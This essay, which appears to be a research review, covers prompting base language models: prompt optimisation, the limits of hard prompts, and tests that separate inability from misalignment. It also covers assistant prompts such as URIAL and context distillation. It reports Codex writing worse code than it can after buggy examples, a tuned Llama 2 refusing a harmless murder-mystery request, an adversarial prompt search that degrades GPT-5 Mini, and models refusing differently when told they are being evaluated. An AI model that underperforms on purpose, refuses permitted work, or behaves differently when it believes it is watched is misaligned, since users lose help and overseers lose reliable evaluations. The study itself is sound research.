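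The comparison is better evidence that prompt search is efficient than that it can ultimately reach higher scores. GRPO barely improved on HotpotQA and got worse on IFBench, and Agrawal and colleagues note that other researchers use up to hundreds of thousands of attempts.

Later tests show that the gains depend heavily on the task. In Hu and Tang's tests, GEPA raised Qwen3.5-4B's held-out score by about 19 points on sorting questions by type, by one or two points on sorting bank queries, and not at all on GSM8K, where the model already scored 95%. GEPA's own scores, based on 16 validation inputs, showed larger gains of 38.8, 18.8 and 6.2 points. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) covers 141 runs on eight models solving chess puzzles. Some runs returned the original prompt, and MIPROv2, an older optimiser, lowered accuracy more often than it raised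 it.

It is also uncertain whether a good prompt will work on another model or benchmark. Prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0% to 62.0%. But *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) found that an advantage on one benchmark often fails to carry over to another, even after switching models.

Researchers disagree about what to search over. GEPA rewrites only instructions, and it beat MIPROv2, which also selects examples. Batorski and Swoboda keep a human-written instruction and search for examples to go with it. On seven classification tasks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their method averaged 82.8%, against 79.6% for APE. They didn't compare it with GEPA, so we can't tell from these results which approach works better.

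A user without scored data can have a model write a prompt from a description of the task. Ikenoue, Tashiro and Kuroyanagi (2025), in *Automatic Prompt Generation via Adaptive Selection of Prompting Techniques*, did this for 23 hard reasoning tasks and raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average from 23.9% to 28.0%, excluding wrongly formatted answers. More than half of that gain came from one task, counting objects, where accuracy rose from 10.8% to 70.0%. On geometric shapes, accuracy fell from 33.6% to 17.6%, so a generated prompt needs testing as much as a handwritten one.

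The results from GEPA onwards come from post-trained models. An assistant could also propose prompts to be tested on a base model, but GEPA's long lists of instructions may not suit a base model, because few documents open with such a list and then continue with the answer. Searching over examples, labels or opening tokens is probably safer.

The same kind of search can find bad prompts. Agrawal and colleagues rewarded GEPA for lowering GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 while keeping the task and the required answer format in the prompt. The search added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended by copying the placeholder "final answer" from the instructions instead of replacing it with a number, so the 10% is a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability.

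### What theory says about the limits of text prompts

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study hard prompts, which are made of ordinary tokens, rather than soft prompts, which are trained vectors. They prove that finding the best hard prompt is NP-hard when its length is limited to a polynomial in the length of the answers, even for a task with a single question and answer. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can find the best prompt in polynomial time for every model and task.

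The proof constructs a transformer for which finding a prompt amounts to solving a logic puzzle. It doesn't show that real models resemble this one, or that a merely good prompt is hard to find. GEPA found large improvements on some tasks in a few thousand attempts. The theorem rules out an efficient method that is guaranteed to succeed, so a failed search can't prove that no good prompt exists.

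Some tasks can't be achieved with any prompt of polynomial length. Yu and colleagues prove that for certain sets of questions, no fixed transformer can be prompted into giving every possible set of answers with a low loss. A simpler version of this limit follows from counting. A vocabulary of T tokens allows Tᴸ different answers of length L, but at most (T + 1)ᵏ prompts of up to k tokens. If k is much smaller than L, there are too few prompts for each answer to have its own.

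These theorems are about arbitrary answers, including random strings. Answers in translation or sentiment analysis follow patterns that the model may already have learned, so a short prompt only has to indicate which patterns to use. Yu and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently long prompt makes a model give much the same answer to different questions if they have the same length and last token. But the necessary length depends on the model, and the theorem doesn't specify it for real models. In Chung and colleagues' experiments, a reasoning model was still improving with 128 worked geometry problems in its prompt.

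Their last main result concerns how well a prompt's score on N examples predicts its score on new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every prompt of up to L tokens is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)} + \sqrt{0.5\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

They show that N must grow roughly in proportion to L for such a guarantee to hold for every model and data distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of up to 100 tokens, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points with 95% confidence would take about 890,000 examples.

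Nobody needs that many examples in ordinary use. The formula applies to the data used for choosing a prompt, and it covers every possible prompt, including any that fits the chosen examples by accident. If a user compares 16 prompts written in advance, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives the same guarantee for all of them with about 320 examples. For one finished prompt on a fresh test set, about 185 are enough, however long the prompt is.

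## Deciding whether the model cannot do the task or was badly asked

When a base model keeps failing at a task, its user has to choose between working on the prompt and looking for a better model. The user can't try every prompt, so the choice rests on indirect evidence. It also depends on what it means for a model to be "able" to do something it doesn't do.

### A definition of misalignment for text predictors

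The most widely discussed definition of misalignment comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex, a GPT model further trained on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub. Codex still learned only to predict the next token. The paper calls a model misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, and it can both output A and distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

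A model counts as capable of a task if a better prompt, fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, or direct changes to its internals can get it to do the task. Success at a second task that requires the first also counts. A model that shows none of these signs may still be capable. The condition that the model can tell situations apart excludes cases where it could not have worked out what the user wanted.

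Beth Barnes, who co-wrote the paper, also proposed using the definition to measure models regularly. Trained labellers would mark outputs that were obviously worse than the model could manage, using lists of what such models can and can't do. Barnes listed near-perfect English spelling and saying "I don't know" as things they can do, and mental arithmetic with more than a few digits as something they can't. If the labelling were accurate enough, a developer could guarantee that fewer than 2% of a model's outputs were obviously misaligned.

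One of Barnes's signs of misalignment is that a new prompt improves the results without adding information that would help a person. GPT-3 shows this sign when it gets much better at two-digit addition after seeing one solved sum, since a person doesn't need an example to answer "What is 48 plus 76?". If the task were a puzzle with an unstated rule, the example would help a person too, and the same improvement would only show that the first prompt was incomplete.

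### Faulty code in the prompt

Chen and colleagues applied their definition to HumanEval, where a model reads a description of a function and writes code that must pass a set of tests. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error or a single wrong character. They then asked Codex to solve a new problem after showing it three problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples. Some prompts also included a comment telling Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs. They tested 158 problems at a temperature of 0.2.

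Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. The instruction helped a little but left most of the problem in place. Even with no examples at all, Codex did significantly worse than it did after correct ones. (The paper plots these pass rates without listing them.)

The result is what one would expect from a text predictor, because a file with three buggy functions will often contain a fourth. The runs with correct examples show that the same weights could write better code. The evidence for the other half of the definition is weaker, because Chen and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code.

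They also considered whether the bugs had confused Codex, so that it couldn't write good code after reading them. They thought this was unlikely to matter much, because GitHub is full of poor code and they had chosen common bugs. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a prompt that gets Codex to write good code again after buggy examples.

The growth of the gap is also hard to interpret, because a stronger model solves more problems to begin with. On ordinary HumanEval prompts, Codex solved 13.2% of the problems with 300 million parameters and 28.8% with 12 billion. If buggy examples made both models fail a quarter of the problems they would otherwise solve, the gap would grow from 3.3 to 7.2 percentage points, even though the larger model was no more likely to copy bugs.

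### Whether a text predictor can be misaligned

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the experiment in the Alignment Newsletter, liked it because it resembled the dangerous kind of misalignment, where a system will "know" how to do what people want but won't be "motivated" to do it. A reader objected that Codex has no motives. The reader argued that a GPT model simulates whatever process might have produced the text so far, and that it was trained to continue buggy code with more buggy code. The reader added that people who are good at using GPT-3 have stopped treating it as an agent that works out what they mean.

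Shah replied that what matters is whether the system solves the user's problem, whatever it was trained to do. An agent that exploits a badly written reward function is also doing what its training rewarded, and researchers call that misalignment. Shah had meant only that Codex lacks a motive to help, not that it has some other motive. Words like "know" don't imply goals either, since we can reasonably say that Google Maps knows about traffic.

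The reader later accepted the term after seeing that the paper's wording doesn't require the model to have a motive. In the paper, "capable" amounts to saying that some prompt gets the model to do the task, and "chooses" to saying that the model returned this output for our prompt.

They still disagreed about stronger systems. The reader saw an advantage in a model without motives, because it has no motive to do harm and a new prompt can redirect it. Shah's best guess, made without much confidence, was that a system capable enough to be dangerous ought to have a motive to help. The definition works under either view for someone trying to get a summary or a translation from a base model.

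### Why a success proves more than a failure

Gwern (2020), a writer who experimented extensively with GPT-3, wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In most cases where GPT-3 had failed, Gwern eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. This rule for testing the model follows from the definition of capability, because one success proves that a suitable prompt exists, while a failure rules out only the prompt that was tried.

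A success proves little if the prompt contained the answer, the model had memorised it, or a guess would often have been right. Guessing is the main worry when a user samples many answers. A model that is right 10% of the time has an 88% chance of being right at least once in 20 tries. On a question with four options, blind guessing has a 99.7% chance of at least one correct answer in 20, so a single success is no evidence of ability.

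Even rare successes are some evidence that a model can do a task if guessing would almost never work. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that undoes a simple cipher. Codex passed the tests on about 0.5% of attempts, while random text would practically never pass.

Small samples also call for a better estimate of pass@k than the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is too low on average when p comes from the same few samples. If c of n sampled answers are correct, Chen and colleagues use

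$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem and average over problems. This is the chance that k answers picked from the n include a correct one. With 2 correct answers out of 20, it puts pass@10 at 76%, where the simpler formula gives 65%. If all 20 answers are wrong, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), and that applies only to the prompt in question.

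### A sequence of tests

The tests below run roughly from cheap to expensive.

| Test | What a success shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the request | The first prompt was at fault | Very little, especially if the new wordings resemble the old one |
| Add examples | The model can do the task once it has seen some, whether it recognised the task or learned it | The examples may be poor, or the task may need written steps |
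| Allow reasoning | The model can do the steps but not all of them at once | The written steps often reveal which one goes wrong |
| Sample many times | The model can sometimes do it, if it beats guessing | The success rate is low under this prompt |
| Test the subskills | The parts are present, though the model may not be able to combine them | Good evidence of inability, if the task can't be done without the missing part |
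| Fine-tune lightly | The ability was probably there already, if the training data can't account for it | The strongest evidence of inability, unless the training itself was poor |

Repeated failures are strong evidence that a model can't do a task, even though no single failure is conclusive. Suppose a capable model would fail each test half the time. Starting from even odds, six independent failures would leave a probability of about 1.5% that the model is capable. Real tests aren't independent, because an awkward number format or a badly chosen label can spoil all of them, so the probability would be higher.

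A model that passes a test of each subskill may still fail the whole task. Chen and colleagues built programming problems by chaining simple operations on a piece of text, such as converting it to lower case or removing every third character. Each added operation divided Codex's pass rate by two or three. At that rate, five more operations would divide it by between 32 and 243, whereas a programmer who can chain two of these operations can chain ten.

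Fine-tuning used to test for an ability has to be light, or it may teach the model that ability. The original GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval problems, and Codex, which began as a GPT model, solved 28.8%. This doesn't show that GPT-3 had the ability all along, because Codex trained on another 100 billion tokens, which for the 12-billion-parameter model took about as much computation as the original pretraining. Chen and colleagues also found that models trained on the code from scratch did as well as those that started from GPT, so the ability must have come largely from the new data. Running the same training on a model with no pretraining is a good check when enough compute is available.

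### Long addition

In 2020 John Wentworth gave long addition as an example of real inability. He wrote that GPT-3 couldn't do it with any prompt, though a model with more predictive power eventually should. GPT-3's published scores fit that view, since even with fifty solved examples it got only 9.3% of five-digit sums right. But the prompts behind those scores didn't let the model write out its steps, and they presented the numbers in a form that is awkward for it.

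The awkwardness comes from the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. The blog post *bpe blues +* reports that GPT's tokenizer keeps 2.0% of four-digit numbers whole, cuts 95.7% into two pieces and cuts 2.4% into three. The two-piece numbers aren't all cut in the same place, so a model can't add two of them just by lining up the pieces. Some early users reported that GPT-3's arithmetic improved greatly when they wrote numbers with commas.

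This effect can be large in later models. *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024) describes a test of 300 sums of numbers between one million and a billion, with eight examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo's tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. The token "123" therefore stands for 1.23 million in the first number and 12.3 million in the second. Commas make the groups start from the right, which gives each group a fixed place value. Adding commas raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 50.3% to 97%, and Claude 2.1's from 28.3% to 100%.

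In the scratchpad test from MIT CSAIL, the model could no longer add from plain examples when a delimiter separated every digit. Despite its title, the test mainly used code-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model trained on code. A scratchpad that wrote out each digit and carry restored much of the lost accuracy, but not to the level of plain examples with ordinary numbers. Asking the model to think step by step, without examples, didn't work at all. Commas between thousands may have helped by themselves, when commas between single digits did not, because they are much more common in ordinary text.

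Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, got much further with the same model. They argued that ordinary worked examples leave the rule for carrying ambiguous. In 182 + 376, the units column doesn't carry and the tens column does, which fits the correct rule but also a rule that the second column always carries. Their "algorithmic" prompt therefore spells out the calculation behind every carry. It also copies the digits still to be added into each step, so that the model always works on the last digit and never has to find, say, the seventh.

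The prompt had three examples with answers of up to five digits. On sums with 19-digit answers, code-davinci-002 got 90.5% right, compared with 9.5% when the examples showed only questions and answers. If all 19 steps were equally reliable, each would have to be about 99.5% accurate to reach 90.5% overall.

| Model | Digits | Prompt | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 5 | 50 plain examples | 9.3 |
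| code-davinci-002 | 19 in the answer | 3 plain examples | 9.5 |
| code-davinci-002 | 19 in the answer | 3 examples with the full algorithm | 90.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 to 9 | 8 examples | 50.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 to 9 | 8 examples, with commas | 97 |
| Claude 2.1 | 7 to 9 | 8 examples | 28.3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 7 to 9 | 8 examples, with commas | 100 |

These successes don't refute Wentworth, because none used the GPT-3 of 2020. They fit his expectation that a later model would manage long addition. But they also make his claim about GPT-3 look less secure, since code-davinci-002 would have seemed just as incapable to anyone who tried only plain examples. A user couldn't simply have given GPT-3 the same prompt, because its limit was 2,048 tokens. The model Zhou and colleagues used had a limit of 8,000, and they stopped at 19 digits because longer sums began to exceed it.

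It is also unclear which ability the algorithmic prompt reveals. When Zhou and colleagues put an error into every step of the examples, accuracy fell to almost zero, whereas errors in a minority of steps did little harm. The model was evidently following the procedure in the prompt rather than recalling how to add. (Random labels, by contrast, had barely affected performance on the classification tasks that Min and colleagues studied.) So the result shows that code-davinci-002 could carry out a long written procedure when the prompt supplied it. Whether that counts as being able to add is partly a matter of definition, but it affects what to expect on other tasks. A user may not see a similar gain on a task for which nobody can write down the steps.

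In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues used a subskill test to improve a prompt. They measured how well the model could multiply a one-digit number by a longer one without help. Accuracy dropped sharply when the longer number had more than three digits, so they wrote a multiplication procedure that used only products within that range. On problems with seven-digit answers, the model scored 79.7% with this procedure and 5.5% with the best ordinary prompt.

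### Looking for the answer inside the model

If a model's weights are open, a researcher can also check whether its internal activity contains the right answer when its output is wrong. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the right answer from that activity. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used probes on six base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) and their post-trained versions.

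One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true. The probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, but some of the models' own answers were poor. Laubrock measured how strongly each model preferred "True" to "False" for every statement. The base version of OLMo 2 ranked a true statement above a false one about 71% of the time, where chance is 50%. The base version of Apertus 1.5 did so only 27% of the time, so it usually ranked the false statement higher. Fine-tuning on example dialogues raised these figures to 99% and 100%.

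The base models seem to have registered whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not". A probe trained on plain statements made the same mistake on negated ones, though Laubrock didn't test whether the probe's outputs matched the models' answers on individual statements. Two other base models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, judged the negated statements perfectly without fine-tuning.

On statements about miscellaneous facts, by contrast, OLMo 2's answers ranked true statements above false ones about 90% of the time, and the probe did so about 94% of the time. The answers already reflected most of what the probe could find, so better questions had little room to improve them. Comparing the two tasks makes it possible to tell a badly asked model from one that doesn't know, which isn't possible from the output alone.

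A probe can also overstate what a model can do. Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and their answers were often near or below chance. Probes did far better, but so did a classifier that used only word frequencies. Since the text itself contained the clues, the probes' success doesn't show that the network had identified who wrote it. Better evidence came from putting labelled examples in the prompt. Sixteen examples reliably improved the answers about short chat messages in 8 of 11 tests on base and post-trained models, while two hardly helped.

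Laubrock then fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. Control versions were trained with random labels or with an unrelated question about the same texts. The model trained with correct labels ranked AI texts above human ones about 94% of the time on articles from a different newspaper and 84% on textbook summaries. The version trained with random labels stayed near chance on both, so practice with the question and its format couldn't explain the gain.

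On the chat messages, however, the correctly trained model fell to about 34%, well below chance. The features that mark AI writing in news were signs of human writing in the chats. If Laubrock had tested only news, light fine-tuning would have seemed to uncover a general ability to recognise AI writing. The model would have looked incapable if the chats had been the only test.

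## Making a base model behave as an assistant by prompt alone

A prompt for translation or classification has to work for one kind of request. An assistant gets requests that the prompt's writer didn't foresee, such as requests for a cocktail recipe, a bug fix or help with a plan to hurt someone. For a base model to handle such requests as an assistant would, the prompt has to establish a character, so that the model can predict how that character would respond.

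### Fourteen sample conversations

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wrote a prompt of this kind for base models at Anthropic. It contains 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it quickly, before the team had designed any tests. The assistant never refuses to help with something dangerous in any of the conversations. The user's message goes at the end of the prompt, and the stop sequence is "Human:", the label for the user's next message.

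The team tested models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. They wrote about 200 pairs of responses, covering helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behaviour, and counted how often a model favoured the better response. To avoid penalising long responses, they scored each response a to a query q by how much more probable the query made it:

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$$

Larger models scored somewhat better even without the prompt, but with it, scores were higher and improved faster with size. Harmlessness also improved, although the prompt contains no examples of it, so the larger models were apparently extending the character to new situations. However, the models were scored on picking the better of two responses, which is easier than writing a good one. They scored highest on honesty, yet Askell and colleagues note that the same models made things up when people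 talked to them.

Some of the other results are weaker than they first appear. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, larger models were more accurate than smaller ones when prompted, but mostly because the prompt made the small ones worse. The prompt also reduced toxic language, and it did so more for larger models when the opening text was itself toxic. But in that test the prompted models were also asked for a "non-toxic" continuation, which may account for part of the reduction.

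The prompt's effect on other tasks also depended on model size. On two tests of Python programming, it lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. The prompted version had the assistant introduce its code with "I've tested this function myself so I know that it's correct", and that sentence alone might make correct code more likely. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered the accuracy of models of every size, but changing the passage's formatting lowered it much more.

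### Context distillation

The 14 conversations took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens these models could read at once. Fine-tuning a model on the conversations would free that space, but it has a different effect from prompting. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on the list learns to count but doesn't predict that a new text will begin with 64.

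Their alternative, context distillation, trains the model to predict without the prompt what it would have predicted with it. The training loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where p₀ is the original model, C is the prompt, X is the text that follows, and p_θ is the model in training, which doesn't see C. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. For a single next token w after the text x, it is

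$$\sum_{w} p_0(w \mid C, x) \log \frac{p_0(w \mid C, x)}{p_\theta(w \mid x)}$$

Suppose the model gives a polite opening word 80% probability with the prompt and 10% without it. If we treat all other words as one alternative, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36 nats. Training pushes the divergence towards zero, where the two distributions are the same.

The researchers ran the prompted 52-billion-parameter model over ordinary pretraining text and Stack Exchange questions and answers. They stored the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each position and grouped the rest into one category. They then trained models of every size to match these probabilities, so the smaller ones also learned from a larger model. The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many tests. Crowdworkers preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time.

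*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a newer version in which the model being trained writes its own responses and the order of the two distributions in the divergence is reversed. The original loss is high when the trained model gives little probability to something the prompted model might write, whereas the reversed loss is high when the trained model writes something the prompted model wouldn't.

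After a prompt has been distilled into a model, putting the prompt back can lower the model's accuracy. *When Context Returns* (2026) found this in 8 of the 14 combinations of models and tasks it tested, where the restored prompt often turned correct answers into wrong ones. Anyone who distils a prompt should therefore test the new model both with and without the prompt.

### URIAL's three examples

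*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023) showed that a much shorter prompt could work. The prompt, URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment"), has 1,011 tokens. It opens by introducing a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, with headings for queries and answers. It then describes the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, requests well-structured and detailed answers, and states that the assistant may refuse controversial topics.

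Three examples follow. In the first, someone asks how to torture a friend who stole their money, and the assistant sympathises, refuses and suggests going to the authorities. The second question is how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the third is about types of renewable energy. The answers to both open with a greeting, give a numbered list with an explanation of each item, and close with a short summary and an offer of more help.

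Lin and colleagues chose this style after comparing base models with their tuned versions token by token. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 queries by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same query and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower often related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The two models' choices differed most often near the start of an answer.

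These figures support the view that the base model already had most of the knowledge in the answers, but they overstate how similar the two models are. The base model always continued text that the chat model had written, so it never had to start a good answer on its own. Also, about 16 tokens in a 200-token answer would fall outside the base model's top three predictions, and just one of them, such as "cannot", could turn compliance into refusal.

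To evaluate the prompt, Lin and colleagues collected 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 scored answers to 800 of them from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the safety of answers to 200 malicious requests. These are the averages over all six qualities:

| Model | Base, simple template | Base, URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
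| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

GPT-4 scored about 4.8. With ordinary, plainly written examples in place of URIAL, Llama 2 7B averaged 3.18. Much of the difference between the two prompts came from safety, where URIAL scored 4.29 and the plain examples scored 1.97. URIAL has the advantage of including a refusal. Using eight examples raised safety to 4.97 but lowered helpfulness from 4.22 to 4.08.

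People also compared 100 pairs of answers. They preferred Mistral with URIAL in 20.0% of cases and the tuned Mistral in 8.9%, and called the rest ties. For Llama 2 70B, they preferred the URIAL version in 16.5% of cases and the tuned version in 8.4%.

One published example is a reason to be cautious about GPT-4's scores. Asked for a twist for a murder mystery, the tuned Llama 2 70B refused on the grounds that such stories might cause harm. The base model with URIAL gave ten ideas, but the last five repeated a single twist, that the killer was someone "previously considered" a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character. This answer was clearly more useful than a refusal, but GPT-4 missed the repetition, giving it full marks for helpfulness and praising its "10 unique ideas".

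### A harder test

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models using MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores a model's answers to a question and a follow-up, each out of 10. This is a different team from the one that developed contextual calibration.

| Model | URIAL, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned, first answer | Tuned, follow-up |
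|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned versions of Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B on first answers, but it lost clearly on the newer Llama models and on GPT-4. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the tuned first-answer score rose by 1.59 points and the URIAL score by only 0.10. URIAL's early successes may therefore have been partly due to weaker post-training in the models it was compared with.

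Part of URIAL's success also came from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding with a penalty on repeated tokens. With those settings, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The tuned model did about equally well under every sampling setting. Removing URIAL's written rules while keeping its examples made no clear difference.

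The content of the examples mattered more than it had in Min and colleagues' classification tests, where random labels did little harm. On Llama 3.1 8B, three correct examples raised the first-answer score from 6.25 to 6.95. When Zhao and colleagues replaced each answer with one from an unrelated category, such as a coding answer to a writing question, the score fell to 3.73. With six examples, shifting every answer to the next question lowered the score from 7.81 to 2.13. But prompting with answers alone gave a score of 6.83, almost as high as with complete examples. The model could evidently pick up the style from the answers, and mismatched pairs taught it that an answer needn't address the question.

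Adding random examples from a high-quality dataset raised first-answer scores until the prompt had about 10 to 30 of them, and then scores levelled off. Choosing the examples worked better than adding random ones. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept the best, and repeated the search for a fifth and sixth. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 6.95 to 7.81, closing about two-thirds of the gap to the tuned model's 8.27.

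Some of that gain probably comes from selection, because the search used the MT-Bench questions themselves. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test that measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, the three added examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate from 7.28% to 8.19%, and Mistral 7B v0.2's only from 8.22% to 8.55%.

### The range of answers

An average score doesn't show whether a prompted base model gives the same kinds of answers as a tuned one. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) examined this in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* with 434 contested questions, such as whether the gender wage gap is a myth. They sampled five answers to each question from the bare Llama 2 7B base model, the base model with URIAL, and the chat model. Similarity in the table is the average share of distinct word stems that two answers to the same question have in common.

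| Version | Helpfulness (1–5) | Average length in words | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.21 | 37 | 0.17 |
| Base with URIAL | 4.00 | 203 | 0.23 |
| Chat | 4.78 | 412 | 0.36 |

The bare base model usually answered yes or no, and could change sides between samples. The chat model usually presented both sides in one long answer and did so consistently. URIAL's answers were in between. On a second set of 50 open-ended questions, base answers that contained information the chat answers lacked were usually poor, so tuning seemed to have removed little of value. The chat model is better for a user who wants one balanced answer, but URIAL may be better for brainstorming, where variety between samples is useful.

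Lake and colleagues also tried to make the base model reproduce the chat model's answers. Their best prompt included a summary of the answer they wanted. On the 50 open-ended questions, the closest of five attempts had a similarity of 0.33 to the chat answer, compared with an average of 0.34 between two of the chat model's own answers. This is good evidence that the base model can produce such answers. It doesn't mean that a user could get them, since a user wouldn't have the summary in advance. Taking the closest of five attempts also favours the base model.

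### Base models in 2026

Newer base models differ widely in how much help they need. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) compared sample outputs from Qwen3 and Llama 3 base models. The Qwen3 models answered in coherent numbered lists and kept a consistent persona, while the Llama 3 models often repeated the prompt or kept returning to the same points. A prompt for Qwen3 may therefore mostly need to set the assistant's manner, while one for Llama 3 may also need to prevent this repetition.

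Format still matters a great deal. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), which covers 120 pairs of base and tuned models, had models make decisions by filling a slot in a partly completed data record at the end of the prompt. Replacing the record with looser wording cut the probability that base models gave to valid decisions from about 90% to below 10%. Copying a tuned model's chat format doesn't solve the problem, because its special markers may be meaningless to the base model. Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used that format, so plain headings like URIAL's are safer.

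Getting a base model to behave safely also takes more than describing the situation in the prompt. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gave the same prompts to Olmo-3-7B and its instruction-tuned version in a 20-item pilot. The tuned version refused 19 to 34 percentage points more often, depending on how the prompt described the situation. The base model was about 11 points more likely to refuse when the prompt described real deployment than when it described a safety evaluation, and the tuned model showed the opposite pattern. A phrase that makes a tuned assistant cautious may therefore not do the same for its base model.

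### Long conversations and copied style

URIAL's low follow-up scores point to a problem with using single exchanges as examples. In a published conversation about a Bloody Mary, Llama 2 7B with URIAL gave a usable recipe, then began its second and fourth replies with "Hello!" as if the user had just arrived. All three of URIAL's examples showed first replies, and two of those began with "Hello!". In Zhao and colleagues' tests, adding more single-exchange examples lowered follow-up scores further, eventually below those of the base model with no examples. Fine-tuning on the same kind of examples raised follow-up scores.

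Including follow-up questions in the prompt's examples helps a base model answer them. Extending URIAL's three examples to two exchanges each raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-exchange examples, with a line separating the two groups, raised it to 6.71, still a point below the tuned model. Adding six examples instead of three gave a lower score.

The style of the examples can also be wrong for the request. A numbered list works for a question about types of renewable energy, but not for a condolence letter or a yes-or-no question. A prompt for general use should therefore include a short answer, a long one and a reply partway through a conversation.

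Every added example takes up space that the conversation may need later. Saving the computation for a fixed prompt avoids repeating it for each request, but the prompt still counts towards the context limit. A single example may be enough for a strong model. On Lin and colleagues' test, Llama 2 70B averaged 4.62 with one example, using 543 tokens, and 4.74 with three.

### Unintended characters

A prompt can also establish a character that its author didn't intend. According to the "persona selection model" of Marks and colleagues, as summarised in *Story Imprinting* (2026), a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports part of this account. It found that directions in a model's internal activity corresponding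 to character traits are present early in pretraining and can still steer the finished assistant.

Without post-training, the prompt has to select the assistant character. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes a test in which a coin flip decides whether an assistant will do a harmless task or a harmful one. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 treats the coin as fair, while the post-trained model gives more probability to the side that leads to the harmless task. *The Assistant Axis* suggests that the helpful human characters in base models become associated with being an AI only during post-training. A prompted base model may therefore imply that it can do things only a person could, such as book a flight, a concern Askell and colleagues raised about their own prompt.

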